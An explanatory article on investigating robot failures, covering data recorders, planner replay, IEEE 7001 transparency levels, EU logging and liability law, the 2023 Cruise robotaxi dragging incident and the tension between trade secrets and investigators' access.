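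The length of a recording affects which mistakes people can find in it. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while some car recorders hold only 30 seconds. If a delivery robot ran out of battery because it chose a long route an hour earlier, a 30-second recording would show only the robot stopping.

Storing a planner's maps is a modest problem. A local planner that makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds makes 306,000 plans in 17 hours. If each plan uses a map of 200 by 200 cells, at one byte per cell, the maps occupy about 12 GB before compression, far less than camera images would.

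Investigators can replay a planning request if they have the map, the start, the goal, the settings and the exact software version. They also need the seed for a random planner and the previous path for some local planners. The robot's recorder needs to store both the map and the raw sensor readings, so that investigators can rerun the planner without having to rebuild the map with the robot's perception software, and can also check the map for perception errors. It also needs to store the chosen plan so that they can check whether the robot followed it.

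According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a record of the robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a program that applies written rules, but a neural network's record would be a long list of numbers that someone would still have to interpret. The paper acknowledges that researchers have yet to work out what to record, how often and for how long, and how to protect privacy. A hospital robot's recorder, for example, would contain images of patients.

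*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) offers a first draft of an open standard for these recorders. For *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged a mock accident with a volunteer wearing a powered exoskeleton. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the recorder's data. They asked what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again, and left questions of compensation and punishment to others.

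### Measuring transparency with IEEE 7001

Standard 7001-2021 from the engineering association IEEE (2021) defines transparency in terms an assessor can test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of that standard, which sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table gives the draft's levels for accident investigators and compares them with what outside testing can supply.

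| Level | What the draft requires for a robot | Could outside testing replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident | No, though other cameras may help |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor commands | No |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions | Partly, because a non-random planner repeats its decisions if its inputs survive |
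| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Partly, because reruns show which inputs mattered but not how the program used them |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Yes, an outsider with the log could build them |

Winfield and colleagues note that level 4 requires access to internal processes, which a robot's programming interface doesn't normally provide.

Rerunning a planner suits level 4 of the draft's levels for users much better. At that level, a robot must be able to answer "what would you do if … ?". A program can change the planner's input as the user describes, run the planner and report the new plan. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered this beyond the state of the art in robotics, along with the level 3 function that answers "why did you just do that?". HEXAR, the system that gives each module its own explainer, has since answered such "why" questions on a service robot.

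A claim that a robot complies with the standard reveals little. Under the draft, level 1 for a single audience is enough, so a robot with a good user manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want assessors to report a level for every audience. They expect the right level to depend on risk. For a fictional hospital cleaning robot, they choose level 3 for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

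The draft defines transparency as honest information from the system or its designers. An independent engineer's counterfactual falls outside this definition, but the engineer can use it to test whether the designers' information is honest. For example, the manual is wrong if it lists 0.65 m gaps as passable and the planner rejects every gap below 0.70 m.

Recorders in early driverless cars fell short of the higher levels. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says their data showed only what went wrong, not why, and companies often shared it voluntarily. IEEE Spectrum reports that a newer standard for self-driving cars follows IEEE 1616, which set basic rules for car recorders in 2004.

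### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A search-based planner can fall under the Act, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July 2026, lists systems based on search and optimisation among the AI technologies that assessors may have to examine. To count as high-risk in a product, the planner must also be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must require an outside safety assessment. A planner that only saves time isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The rules may therefore cover a planner that could steer a robot into a patient, but not one that merely leaves the robot standing in a corridor.

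Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The full text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't establish whether a robot must store its maps or random seeds. Outside testing can't meet this duty because a rerun creates a new event instead of recording the original one.

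*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough where people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or take over, which a planner's log doesn't record.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Where relevant, providers must also describe how to collect and read the logs. An outside test can check this information, but the provider must still supply it. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

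Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and access to essential services. A robot's choice of path will rarely qualify. Where the right applies, the explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Rerunning the system with different inputs could show which inputs changed its output, but only the deployer knows what its staff did with that output.

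The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A model already on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

For robots, the amendment's treatment of machinery matters more than the delay. Most robot arms and mobile robots count as machinery, and the Act's logging and information duties will no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's duties on logging, information, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but the list omits Articles 26 and 86. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on the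 content of rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to cegate, a commercial guide. Its Annex III requires the software-based safety systems of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An A* planner with fixed rules would probably fall outside this clause. The records serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the clause gives an injured person no access to them. The annex also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to tell operators what the machine will do and why. A tested counterfactual could form part of that message.

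An injured person has a better route through the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A counterfactual can support the causal link, but whether the product is defective depends on this safety standard.

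Outside testing can also help a claimant get the maker's records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. If a robot knocks a visitor over and an expert shows that the same model drives into a dummy in 17 of 20 reruns, that should make a claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to hand over relevant logs and test reports.

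If the maker fails to disclose them, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect. The court must also presume one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused it. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, for instance because the technology is complex, may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption. A robot that simply stops and delays a delivery usually causes none of the damage the directive covers, such as injury or damage to private property.

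### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her, then began another manoeuvre and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reconstruct the events from the report of an outside investigation, which Cruise commissioned and published with redactions.

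Witnesses or street cameras could in principle have established the two impacts, the dragging, and where the taxi stopped, but not why it moved again. A car that had lost track of the pedestrian would have looked the same from the pavement as one that had detected her and moved anyway.

According to the company's records, as reported in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, the software didn't recognise that another vehicle was about to hit a pedestrian. It lost track of her after that impact, and when the robotaxi began to move again, the software no longer took into account that the car had just run over a presumed pedestrian. It also failed to detect her under the car, although her legs were partly visible to a camera.

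Query access to the planner would have helped only in combination with these records. An investigator could have added a pedestrian beneath the car to the planner's input and checked whether the planner kept the car still. If it did, the failure lay in the information the planner had received. But the investigator would still have needed the log to know that the original input contained no such pedestrian.

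The conclusion here also depends on what is allowed to change. According to the commissioned report's summary, the taxi attempted a manoeuvre meant to improve safety, which went wrong because the car hadn't detected the pedestrian. If only the software can change, the obvious remedy is better detection. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also considers how Cruise operated its cars. Cruise could have required a remote worker's approval before a car moved after a crash with a pedestrian, or kept a safety driver in each car. Either policy could have prevented the dragging, even with the same faulty software.

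Some of the most important facts had nothing to do with the planner. The contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Investigators could learn who knew what, and when, only from staff and the company's messages and call records.

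Both reconstructions depend on a report that Cruise paid for. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* calls it extensive but incomplete in some ways, and outsiders can't judge whether the redacted passages would change the findings.

### Trade secrets and investigators' access

Makers have valid reasons to restrict access to a planner. A competitor could copy code or network weights that took years to develop. Publishing how a robot works may also help attackers. Winfield and colleagues say that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence in security, and that explanations can reveal personal information.

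However, an investigator who sees only what the maker releases can't tell whether an omission is harmless or self-serving. The people most affected by a failure, such as the pedestrian in San Francisco, have the least access to evidence about it. If secrecy always took priority over disclosure, a maker could avoid an adverse finding by keeping few records and releasing only some of them.

The Product Liability Directive is meant to balance disclosure against confidentiality. Courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, must consider trade secrets, and can restrict who sees the evidence.

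Another compromise is controlled query access, in which the maker runs the planner on its own premises with inputs the investigator chooses, without showing the code. To confirm that this is the planner that failed, the robot's recorder could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. The maker might limit the number of runs, because someone with enough outputs could train an imitation of the planner. A limit of 5,000 runs would still allow an evolutionary search of 1,000 runs with several repeats of the most important scenes.

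Such access would help investigators establish causes, but they would still need the requirements, test reports and operating rules to judge whether anyone failed to meet a standard. These documents usually reveal much less about how to build a planner than its code does, so trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold them. For example, an investigator couldn't assess Cruise's conduct without its rule on when a car could move after a crash, and that rule would be of little use to a competitor.
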